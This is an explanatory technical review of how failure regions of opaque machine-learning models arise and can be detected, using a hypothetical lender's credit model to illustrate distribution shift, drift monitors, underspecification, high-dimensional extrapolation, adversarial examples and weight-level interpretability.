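# Detecting and predicting where opaque machine-learning models fail in deployment

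## What a failure region is and how to specify one

A failure region of a machine-learning model is a set of inputs on which the model's error exceeds a stated limit. A model can have such regions and still score well on average, because the average also includes a much larger number of inputs that the model handles well. Banks and hospitals that rely on models want to find these regions early, but they are hard to notice because the software keeps returning answers of the usual form, without an error message. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call these silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 sources.

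The model is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, and returns an output, such as the probability that the borrower will default. Its behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the known outcomes of past cases. A simple credit score may have twenty parameters, and an analyst can read off how much an extra year of employment lowers the predicted risk. A neural network or a thousand combined decision trees have far too many parameters for that. Such a model is opaque, meaning that a person cannot tell from its parameters how it will treat a given input.

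Before release, developers run the model on a held-out test set, examples kept out of training, and average the error. That average estimates how well the model will do on new inputs from the same source, but it doesn't show where the errors lie. A model with 95 percent accuracy may make its errors more or less at random, or it may get every case of one kind wrong, if that kind makes up 5 percent of the data.

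*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its overall AUROC was 0.87. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The AUROC was 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on patients without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Drains appeared in 80 percent of the positive test cases, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected these easier cases.

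In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used software to group chest X-rays by visual similarity and by the model's predictions, a technique called slice discovery. Accuracy was near 90 percent in most groups but below 60 percent in some, and grouping by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal these weak groups. In a skin-lesion data set, they found a group of 738 images with 5 percent accuracy. Only 17 of these lesions were malignant, so nearly all the errors were benign lesions that the model classified as cancer. The grouping probably gathered these false positives together because it used the model's predictions.

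### A lender with one bad slice

A hypothetical lender grants 100,000 loans a year, and its model predicts 4,000 defaults. One slice, or describable subgroup of the data, is self-employed borrowers with new accounts.

| | Loans a year | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, new account | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 300 (15%) |
| All other borrowers | 98,000 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
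| Total | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4,200 |

Defaults in the slice are three times the prediction, but the total is only 5 percent above it. If loans defaulted independently of one another, the standard deviation of the yearly total would be only about 62, and an excess of 200 would stand out. But unemployment and interest rates affect many borrowers at once, so a credit manager who sees 4,200 defaults instead of 4,000 can easily attribute the excess to the economy and has no reason to look at the self-employed. The lender also learns late, because it doesn't know whether a loan defaulted until 12 months after granting it. This wait between prediction and outcome is called the label delay.

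### The formal definition

Write X for the input, Y for the outcome, f for the model and ℓ(f(X), Y) for the loss, a number that measures the error on one case. The expected loss at an input x is

r(x) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x],

the average loss over all cases with that input. Given a limit c, the failure region is

R = {x : r(x) > c}.

The size of a failure region R is P(X ∈ R), the share of inputs that fall in it. Its severity is E[ℓ | X ∈ R], the average loss inside it. The region contributes its size times its severity to the overall average loss, so a small region can be severe and barely change the test score.

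In the lender example, Y is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan, and the loss is Y minus the predicted probability. Each default in the slice then counts +0.95 and each repaid loan −0.05, so the average loss is 0.15 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.10, or ten percentage points. The slice has size 0.02, so it contributes 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 to the overall average, which is the 200 extra defaults in 100,000 loans. With a limit of five percentage points, the slice is a failure region.

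The choice of loss affects which regions count as failures. Squared error, a common choice, gives the slice an average loss of 0.1375. Only 0.01 of that comes from the wrong prediction. The other 0.1275 comes from chance, since nobody can tell from the application which 15 percent will default. A group for which the model correctly predicts 15 percent would also have an average loss of 0.1275. A lender that set its limit on squared error would therefore end up searching for risky borrowers instead of wrong predictions. The signed loss can miss failures too, because the errors cancel if the model is too optimistic about half of a slice and too pessimistic about the other half.

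Hardly any two applications are identical, so nobody observes r(x) directly. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, choose a few attributes Z, such as age and race, and fit a second model that estimates the expected loss for each value of Z. They then compute the worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the data. This equals the average loss over the worst α of cases, which is called conditional value at risk in finance. For the lender, it is 10 points at α = 2 percent and 5 points at α = 4 percent, because a group twice the size of the slice must be half filled with borrowers whom the model gets right. Li and colleagues also find the smallest α at which the worst average stays within the limit. If the lender's limit is 5 points, this α is 4 percent, so every larger group is acceptable on average,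 but smaller ones may not be.

Examining a model's errors one attribute at a time is not enough. For example, the error of a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin varied far more across combinations of age and race than either attribute alone suggested.

Calling a set of failures a "region" also implies that failures cluster, which is an empirical claim. *Where World Models Break* (2026) supports this claim for models that predict how a simulated environment will respond to actions. A search first found inputs on which the models made large errors. The models then made larger errors on new valid inputs near those than on inputs near random points. This result comes from a few simulated tasks, and how far it applies to loan applications is an open question.

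### Three kinds of shift

Some failure regions exist at release. Others appear or grow later because of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose the lender starts advertising in an invoicing app for freelancers, and the slice grows from 2,000 to 10,000 of the lender's 100,000 loans. The model is the same and no type of borrower has become riskier, but the unexpected defaults rise from 200 to 1,000.

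Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a recession might double the share of defaulters from 4 to 8 percent without changing what applications look like among either defaulters or those who repay. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default then rise by a factor of about 2.1 for every applicant, so a borrower whose risk was correctly forecast at 5 percent before the recession now has a risk of almost 10 percent. The ranking of borrowers by risk stays the same, but the model's forecast probabilities are all too low.

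Concept drift means that P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes for a given input, changes while P(X), the distribution of inputs, stays the same. For example, suppose a delivery platform cuts its couriers' pay. Couriers applying for loans still report last year's income, so their applications look the same as before, but more couriers default.

These pure types are idealisations. Label shift, for example, also changes P(Y|X). *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) calls joint shifts, in which several parts change together, the most realistic category. Lenders have tabular data, where a change in the link is the most likely suspect. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes such changes as prevalent in tabular data because tables leave out variables that matter. The couriers' current pay is one such variable. *Explaining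 Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which concept shift was the main contributor to lost performance across a wide range of real examples.

When two kinds of shift happen together, an analyst can still estimate how much each adds to the error. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) first change the mix of inputs while holding the old error per input fixed, and then change the error. Suppose the lender's slice grows from 2 to 10 percent of loans while its error doubles from 10 to 20 points. The overall average rises from 0.2 to 2.0 points, with 0.8 points of the increase coming from the new mix (0.08 × 10) and 1.0 from the changed link between inputs and outcomes (0.10 × 10).

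### Why the model fails there

The lender's table is compatible with three different causes, and each calls for a different repair.

The training data may have included too few self-employed borrowers with new accounts, so the model treats them like more common types of borrower. More examples would help. Alternatively, the data may have been sufficient but the model too simple. A model that adds up separate effects for self-employment and account age cannot represent a risk that arises only when the two occur together. More data of the same kind would not fix this, and the lender needs a more flexible model. A third possibility is that the model was right when the lender built it, but the link between these traits and risk has since changed. In that case, old examples make the predictions worse, and the model can learn the new link only from loans made after the change.

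Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2021), in *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning*, classify the sources of failure similarly, but they group sparse and shifted data together, since both leave the model without relevant examples, and add a category for noise, where the input does not determine the outcome. For noise, they recommend that the system abstain. They also show why the model's own confidence is a poor guide to these problems. In their example, an image classifier mislabelled a garment with 0.94 confidence when its training data held hardly any similar items.

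A lender can tell the causes apart with data it already has. It can count such borrowers in the training set, check whether the model was already wrong about them there, and compare the slice's default rate from year to year.

### Measures of a model and of its monitor

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 5 percent of the loans with a forecast of 5 percent default. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can lose its calibration while its AUROC stays the same. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, observed this in loans from the American platform LendingClub. They trained models on loans from 2013 and tested them on loans from 2016, by which time the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent.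 A logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.64 on held-out 2013 loans and 0.65 on 2016 loans. But predicted and observed default rates differed by 7 to 8 points on average across the three kinds of model they tried. Shifting all the predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale removed 64 to 93 percent of that error, as one would expect under label shift. They do not conclude that label shift was the cause, because the data set lacks the loan terms and dates needed to rule out that the two years differ in which loans were included.

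A monitor is a procedure that runs beside a deployed model and raises an alarm when a score crosses a threshold. Its false alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the theory, defines this rate as one divided by the mean time to a false alarm, so a monitor that averages one false alarm every 100 days has a rate of 0.01 a day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by simulating 30 days in which the data did not change. The population stability index, a measure of change often used by credit analysts, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 and on none with 300. Another detector gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the changes Singh then introduced.

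Detection delay is the time from the start of a failure to the first alarm. Reducing false alarms lengthens it. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), if a monitor must run for γ observations on average before a false alarm, then for large γ its delay is at least about log γ / I, where I (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the data after the change differ from the data before. For a normally distributed score whose mean moves by half a standard deviation, I is 0.125. The minimum delay is then roughly 55 observations at one false alarm per 1,000 observations, and roughly 74 at one per 10,000. The added delay is short when observations arrive quickly, but the lender's outcomes take a year, and during that year it grants another 2,000 loans in the bad slice.

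There is little evidence on how well monitors work in practice. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Nine of them evaluate it in live production, and 45 report no formal evaluation.

### What to settle before searching or monitoring

Anyone who sees the results before setting a limit can always choose one that the model passes. Shoeibi and colleagues therefore recorded and dated their thresholds and decision rules before running the analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which is non-binding and excludes generative AI, similarly calls for development to begin with a clear statement of the model's purpose. Anyone specifying a failure region has to write down five choices.

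**The loss.** The lender uses the default rate minus the predicted rate, for the reasons above.

**The limit.** A limit of five percentage points needs a minimum slice size, because among thousands of tiny slices some will exceed it by chance. Singh, Xia and colleagues require an expert to choose both the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance worth an alarm. The lender might set the minimum size at 1,000 loans a year. It also needs a rule for sampling error. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) studies drops in a credit model's ability to separate good borrowers from bad. It confirms a breach only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval lies beyond the threshold. By that rule, the lender's slice is a confirmed breach, because the interval for its gap runs from about 8.4 to 11.6 points. A slice of 60 loans with nine defaults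 would have the same 15 percent default rate, but its interval would run from about 1 to 19 points, so the breach would not be confirmed.

**The intended range of inputs.** *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the probability of failure as the sum of the probabilities of all inputs that the model gets wrong. The same model can therefore have a different failure probability in each use, and the figure is meaningful only with a description of that use, including which products or borrowers the model is applied to and in what proportions.

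**Costs of misses and false alarms.** Suppose an unexpected default costs the lender as much as 50 manual reviews, and that reviews would prevent the 200 extra defaults. Missing the slice for a year then costs as much as 10,000 reviews. Catching it means reviewing its 2,000 applications, for a net saving worth 8,000 reviews. A false alarm that sends 2,000 sound applications to review costs 2,000 reviews, so the lender should tolerate up to four false alarms for each real failure it catches. Halme and Koivunen note that gains and losses in financial markets compound, so the penalty for late detection may grow exponentially rather than in proportion to the delay.

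An alarm is useful only if somebody knows which fallback to use, such as returning to an older model, stopping lending to the group, or passing its applications to a person. For the lender's slice, manual review means about eight applications per working day. If the limit were so low that half of all applications crossed it, loan officers would have to review 200 a day and would soon approve them without reading them.

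## Why good test scores leave failure regions unknown

An average test score does not show which inputs a model gets wrong, and two properties of modern models make those inputs hard to predict. The models have so many parameters that two with equal scores can fail on different inputs. Their inputs also have so many features that even a very large data set leaves out most kinds of input, and a model can fail on inputs similar to ones it handles correctly.

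### Many models fit the same data

Training looks for parameters that make the error small on the training examples. If many sets of parameters do this equally well, incidental details such as the random seed decide which one the developer gets. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source.

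The paper's simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average time D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can determine only this difference. A setting with β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days gives growth of 0.2 per day, as does one with β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days, so both fit the early counts equally well. But the model predicts that 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak under the first setting, and less than 5 percent under the second.

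The same thing happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of these photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose more than 20-fold, to 2.4 points. The copies that did best on ordinary photographs were not reliably the best on pixelated ones. The copies varied much less under some other changes, such as brightness, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Even on ordinary photographs, two copies with almost the same accuracy gave different answers for an average of 16 percent of the images.

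A medical model in the same study predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of it, using five seeds for each of three network designs. On the standard test set, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should barely affect a model that relies on physiology alone, but the scores fell and spread further apart. In two versions that differed only in their seed, most of the decisions that flipped in one were for different patients or times from those that flipped in the other. The versions evidently depended on hospital routine to different degrees.

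Simple models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use one in place of another with almost no loss of accuracy. The models did about equally well on British participants, but their ranking on that group barely predicted their ranking on non-British participants (rank correlation 0.135). Similarly, in a lender's data, years at an address and years with a bank may be almost interchangeable for established customers, but not for people who have just moved to the country.

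Suppose the training data for the lender's bad slice contained only 20 self-employed borrowers with new accounts, two of whom defaulted. The chance of exactly two defaults is 19 percent if the true default rate is 5 percent, and 23 percent if it is 15 percent. The data hardly favour either rate, so the model's forecast for this group depends mostly on how it generalises from other borrowers.

Comparing retrained copies of a model does not reveal every failure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from flaws in the data that cause the same errors in every copy. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any accurate model trained on those images would have learned to use the marks, so agreement between copies would not have been evidence that they were right.

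*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a recent speech-recognition model. The researchers adapted the model six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, each time from the same starting parameters. On held-out audiobooks, the share of words it got wrong varied by only 0.04 percentage points between runs. That share varied by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, and the run that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

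The same study also shows that the usual error bars are too narrow. On another data set, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between training runs, but the 95 percent confidence interval computed from a single run was 1.76 points wide. That interval reflects the choice of test recordings and leaves out the variation from training. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar point about medical imaging, where differences between seeds mean that more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another.

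More data sometimes reduced the effect of the random seed. Ginjala and colleagues compared this effect with that of a major design choice, how strongly the model compresses the audio. With 460 hours of recordings, the seed had the larger effect on 23 of 30 measures of fairness between groups. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, it had the larger effect on only 6. But going from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings increased the variation between seeds, as did training three times on the same data instead of once.

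*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concludes that a score on data from the original source cannot identify the model that will do best elsewhere unless the developer adds assumptions. If birds in the training photographs nearly always appear in natural surroundings, a model can recognise either the bird or the background, so someone has to supply the knowledge that the label refers to the bird. Adding such knowledge need not reduce accuracy. When D'Amour and colleagues removed the time of day from the kidney model's inputs, it scored just as well on the standard test.

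Equally accurate models can also disagree about cases from the original source. In lending, one model may deny a loan that another would approve (*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, 2026). *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) measures this disagreement with a conflict ratio, the share of models that give the less common prediction for a case. If 60 of 200 models would reject an applicant, the ratio is 0.3. The study examined more than two million decision trees of similar accuracy on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. For 52 percent of the cases, at least one tree disagreed with the others.

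That figure overstates the problem, since a case counts even if only one tree in two million disagrees. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), the important measure is how far the models' predictions overlap, and disagreement may be much milder than worst-case analysis suggests. Looking for disagreement also takes fairly little computation. Frohnapfel and colleagues found conflicts for 48 percent of the COMPAS cases with only 500 models. In their other experiments, varying the training data as well as the seed and settings was important, because models trained on identical data agreed too often, even on cases designed to be toss-ups.

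### The data cannot cover the input space

Suppose the lender's application form has 30 yes/no questions. The answers can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. A year's 100,000 loans can cover at most 100,000 of these combinations, which is less than 0.01 percent. Each question doubles the number of combinations, so even a form with 17 questions has more possible combinations than the lender has loans in a year.

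A model can work with so few examples because it assumes some regularity. For example, a model that adds up one effect per answer has only 31 parameters, and 100,000 loans are plenty to estimate them. If the effects really do add up, its forecasts will also be good for combinations that nobody has seen. The model may therefore be right about those combinations, but the lender has no outcomes for them to check the assumption against. A test set from the same source has the same gaps. Only formal verification, a proof that holds for all inputs, would avoid them.

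### Prediction as extrapolation

A model should be more reliable on new inputs that fall between its training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 features, new inputs almost never do. The paper calls a prediction interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training data, meaning that the input equals some weighted average of training examples, and extrapolation otherwise. With a single feature, the hull is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the data.

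With many features, the convex hull of the training examples contains very little of the space. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples, and to 0 if there are fewer. This threshold is about 18 million examples for 60 features and 11 trillion for 100.

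Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues measured how many ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, using internal features computed by a trained network. The share was 90 percent with 10 features, 26 percent with 20, and only 1 percent with 30, despite a million training images.

But extrapolation in this sense is a poor predictor of failure. These classifiers are very accurate, and Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that extrapolation does not indicate how well a model will do on new data. On the lender's form, each set of 30 yes/no answers is a corner of a 30-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. Every new combination therefore counts as extrapolation, even if the applicant differs from a thousand past borrowers only in having asked for paperless statements.

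How far an input lies outside the hull, and in which direction, is more informative than whether it lies outside. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also finds that all test images fall outside the hull, but calls the extent "significant yet limited". How well a model can extrapolate also depends on the function it has to learn. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves that reliable extrapolation is possible even with infinitely many input variables if the function has a suitable structure, in which the variables differ in importance in a known way. A lender does not know whether default risk has such a structure, but having many features does not by itself make extrapolation fail.

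### Errors close to ordinary inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too faint to see. These examples show that a model can fail on an input that closely resembles one it handles correctly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues investigated whether such failures follow from the geometry of high-dimensional space.

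"Adversarial Spheres" studies an artificial problem that can be analysed exactly. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the model has to tell which. After training on 50 million points, a network made no errors on 20 million random test points. By itself, that result only limits how high the error rate can be, and a deliberate search still found errors. The nearest error found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

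The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n, or 0.045 when n is 500. If the model misclassifies the 1 percent of points with the highest first coordinate, its errors form a cap around one pole. The first coordinate is roughly normally distributed, so the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a first coordinate of 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10. Most of the sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so a typical correct point is about 0.10 from an error.

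A cap is also the best case. By a known theorem, no other error set of the same size is further from the average point. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that for any model with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Reducing the error rate helps only slowly. Going from one error in 100 to one in 100 million raises the distance in 500 dimensions from about 0.10 to 0.25.

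Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler model with interpretable parameters. It multiplies the square of each of 500 coordinates by a coefficient and adds up the results, and it is free of errors only if every coefficient lies in a certain range. After training on a million points, the model had 325 coefficients outside that range. Yet it made no errors on 20 million test points, and its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰, because the effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out for a typical point. A model can therefore have mostly wrong coefficients and still pass any feasible random test. Such errors are not inevitable, since a model trained on 50 million points had every coefficient in the correct range.

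The theorem is about spheres, and real data are less uniform. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1 percent of the images but was an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network had a similar error rate, 0.7 percent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. Geometry therefore cannot fully explain why the network's errors were so close to typical images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) came to the same conclusion after measuring real data sets.

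Later work links a classifier's robustness to the shape of the data. According to *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023), a classifier can resist small changes to its inputs only if the data are concentrated in small parts of the input space. A stronger form of concentration guarantees that such a classifier exists, though training may not find it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that if the data lie on a thin surface in a large space, many directions lead off that surface. A model can classify points on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it, where it had no training examples.

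These errors matter less to the lender than their closeness suggests. The network's error rate in the sphere experiment was below one in ten million. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 loans a year would meet an error less than once a century, unless applicants deliberately looked for one. Errors in a slice with 2,000 loans a year would matter more, because ordinary applicants fall into it every day. Adversarial examples do show that similarity to past borrowers does not guarantee a correct forecast.

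### Real failures have structure

Most of the 1.07 billion combinations never occur. If the 30 yes/no features record the answers to ten questions with three options each, such as employed, self-employed or retired, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations are possible, which is fewer than the number of loans the lender makes in a year. Real applicants also cluster in some of these combinations. This makes the model's task easier while the same kinds of people apply, but a new advertising channel can bring in applicants with combinations that no earlier applicant had.

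Failures may also depend on only a few features at a time. From 1999 to 2004, the US standards institute NIST studied software faults. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two parameters caused most of them, and that all or nearly all involved no more than six. Testers therefore try to cover every combination of a few parameters instead of every complete input. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) applies this idea to machine learning and measures what share of the possible small combinations a data set contains. The following numbers are for 30 yes/no features and 100,000 loans.

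| Features considered together | Possible combinations | Average loans per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 1,740 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 32,480 | 12,500 |
| 6 | 38 million | 1,563 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.0001 |

The number of loans per combination rises so much because each loan counts towards many combinations, including 435 pairs. But rare combinations have far fewer loans than the average. If six independent traits each occur in a tenth of borrowers, all six will occur together in one loan per million. It is also uncertain how far NIST's finding applies to learned models, because they can combine all their inputs in every prediction. Wrong forecasts are also harder to detect than software bugs, which a single run can expose, because a single default is almost no evidence of whether a forecast of 5 percent was right.

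The lender's bad slice involves two features, and checking one at a time would miss it. Suppose 20,000 of the borrowers are self-employed and 10,000 have new accounts. The 200 extra defaults raise the default rate by one point among all self-employed borrowers and by two points among all borrowers with new accounts, both well below the lender's limit of five points. They raise it by ten points among self-employed borrowers with new accounts.

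Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, found something similar in a model that uses a short window of hardware measurements to forecast how many instructions a computer processor will execute per second. On a random test split, the model's average error was only 0.4 percent, but for some programs individual errors reached about 24 percent. The average was low partly because successive windows share four of their five time steps, so a random split puts near-copies of many test windows into the training set. When the researchers held out one whole program at a time, the average error rose to 0.9 percent.

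Sanad and colleagues then found that the worst 1 percent of test windows were distributed differently from the training data on all eight input features, which would be unlikely if the errors were random noise. But the distributions overlapped so much that no threshold on a single feature could separate bad windows from good ones. They next used all eight features together without trying smaller combinations, so it is unclear whether two or three would have been enough.

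To use all the features at once, the researchers had a network compress each window into a short list of numbers, then grouped windows with similar lists. Windows in the same group tended to have errors of similar size, whichever program they came from. In one experiment, the researchers gave each group its own error margin, based on its training errors, and tested the margins on programs left out of training. These margins averaged 2.9 percent and contained the true value 96 percent of the time. A single margin for all inputs had to be 20 percent to do slightly better. In a harder test with two types of processor core, however, the group margins contained the true value less than half the time for one new program, canneal.

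This evidence comes from one model and one task, with failures defined as the largest errors. But it is consistent with the clusters of errors that Bissoto and colleagues found in medical images. If failures share a structure, some past failures can help predict where new ones will occur.

### What the number of dimensions rules out

Once somebody has named a group, the precision of its measured default rate depends on how many loans it contains, not on how many questions each borrower answered. With 2,000 loans, the lender can measure the rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, whether its form has 30 questions or 3,000. More features make it harder to know which group to measure, because the number of possible groups grows so quickly. A search can still succeed if the failure affects many borrowers and depends on either a few features or a pattern that another model can learn.

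When inputs have many dimensions, sampling cannot check every kind of input. Without assumptions about how the model behaves between the cases tested, no realistic number of good outcomes can establish that no failure region remains. Rare and new combinations of inputs are the hardest to check. The lender sees only one outcome a year for a combination that occurs once in 100,000 loans. If a combination first appears when the lender enters a new market, the lender sees no outcomes for it until 12 months after the first such loan.

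## What inspecting a model's weights and activations reveals

Tests cover only the inputs that people try. In principle, anyone who has the file of numbers that makes up a model could work out how it will treat every other input. They can examine the weights, which are parameters set during training that stay the same for every input, and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular input.

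### Many sets of weights give the same model

A neural network consists of units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the lender has a tiny network for self-employed applicants. Its only input is the age x of the applicant's account in years, and it has two hidden units, which lie between input and output:

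h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

forecast = 5 − h₁ + h₂

The forecast default risk is 5 percent for a new account, falls to 4 percent at one year and stays there.

Swapping the two hidden units, along with their weights, changes the list of weights but not the forecasts. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 also leaves the forecasts unchanged, because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c. If the first unit is rescaled this way, it becomes max(0, 100x), and the forecast becomes 5 − 0.01h₁ + h₂. An analyst who used the first weight to measure how much account age matters would get 1 from the original network and 100 from the rescaled one. The product of the weights along the path from input to output is the same in both networks (1 × −1 = 100 × −0.01).

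A layer of 100 ReLU units can be reordered in 100! ways, or about 10¹⁵⁸, and each unit can be rescaled by any positive factor, without changing the network's outputs, as long as the connected weights are adjusted to match. Comparing two networks weight by weight therefore cannot show whether they behave alike. D'Amour and colleagues had to compare their 50 image classifiers by their predictions.

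The lender's tiny network is simple enough to read in full, and it forecasts a 5 percent default rate for new accounts. But reading its weights doesn't reveal that 15 percent of these borrowers actually default, because that information is in the loan outcomes.

### Features spread over many units

Superposition further complicates the inspection of large networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur in a photograph. In superposition, a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units.

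Suppose two units must represent three features. The network can give each feature a direction in the plane of the two activations, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The scheme works without error when the features occur one at a time. If the first two occur together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the reading for each is only 0.5.

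In this example, the first unit responds to all three features, so a weight attached to it has no single meaning. The network is right about each feature alone but wrong about a rare combination, which suggests one way failure regions could arise.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. The best-known evidence for it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier with a unit that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that they would need a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the features in such networks. A sparse autoencoder converts the activations into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

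In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and others had misread this evidence. He retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. He explains most of the remaining mixtures as units that grew from one meaning to a neighbouring one. For example, a unit in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a unit's activation) have one main job, though he says the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

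The essay has critics. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings.

Even if each unit has a clear meaning, a single prediction may involve too many units to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open language models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has far more units.

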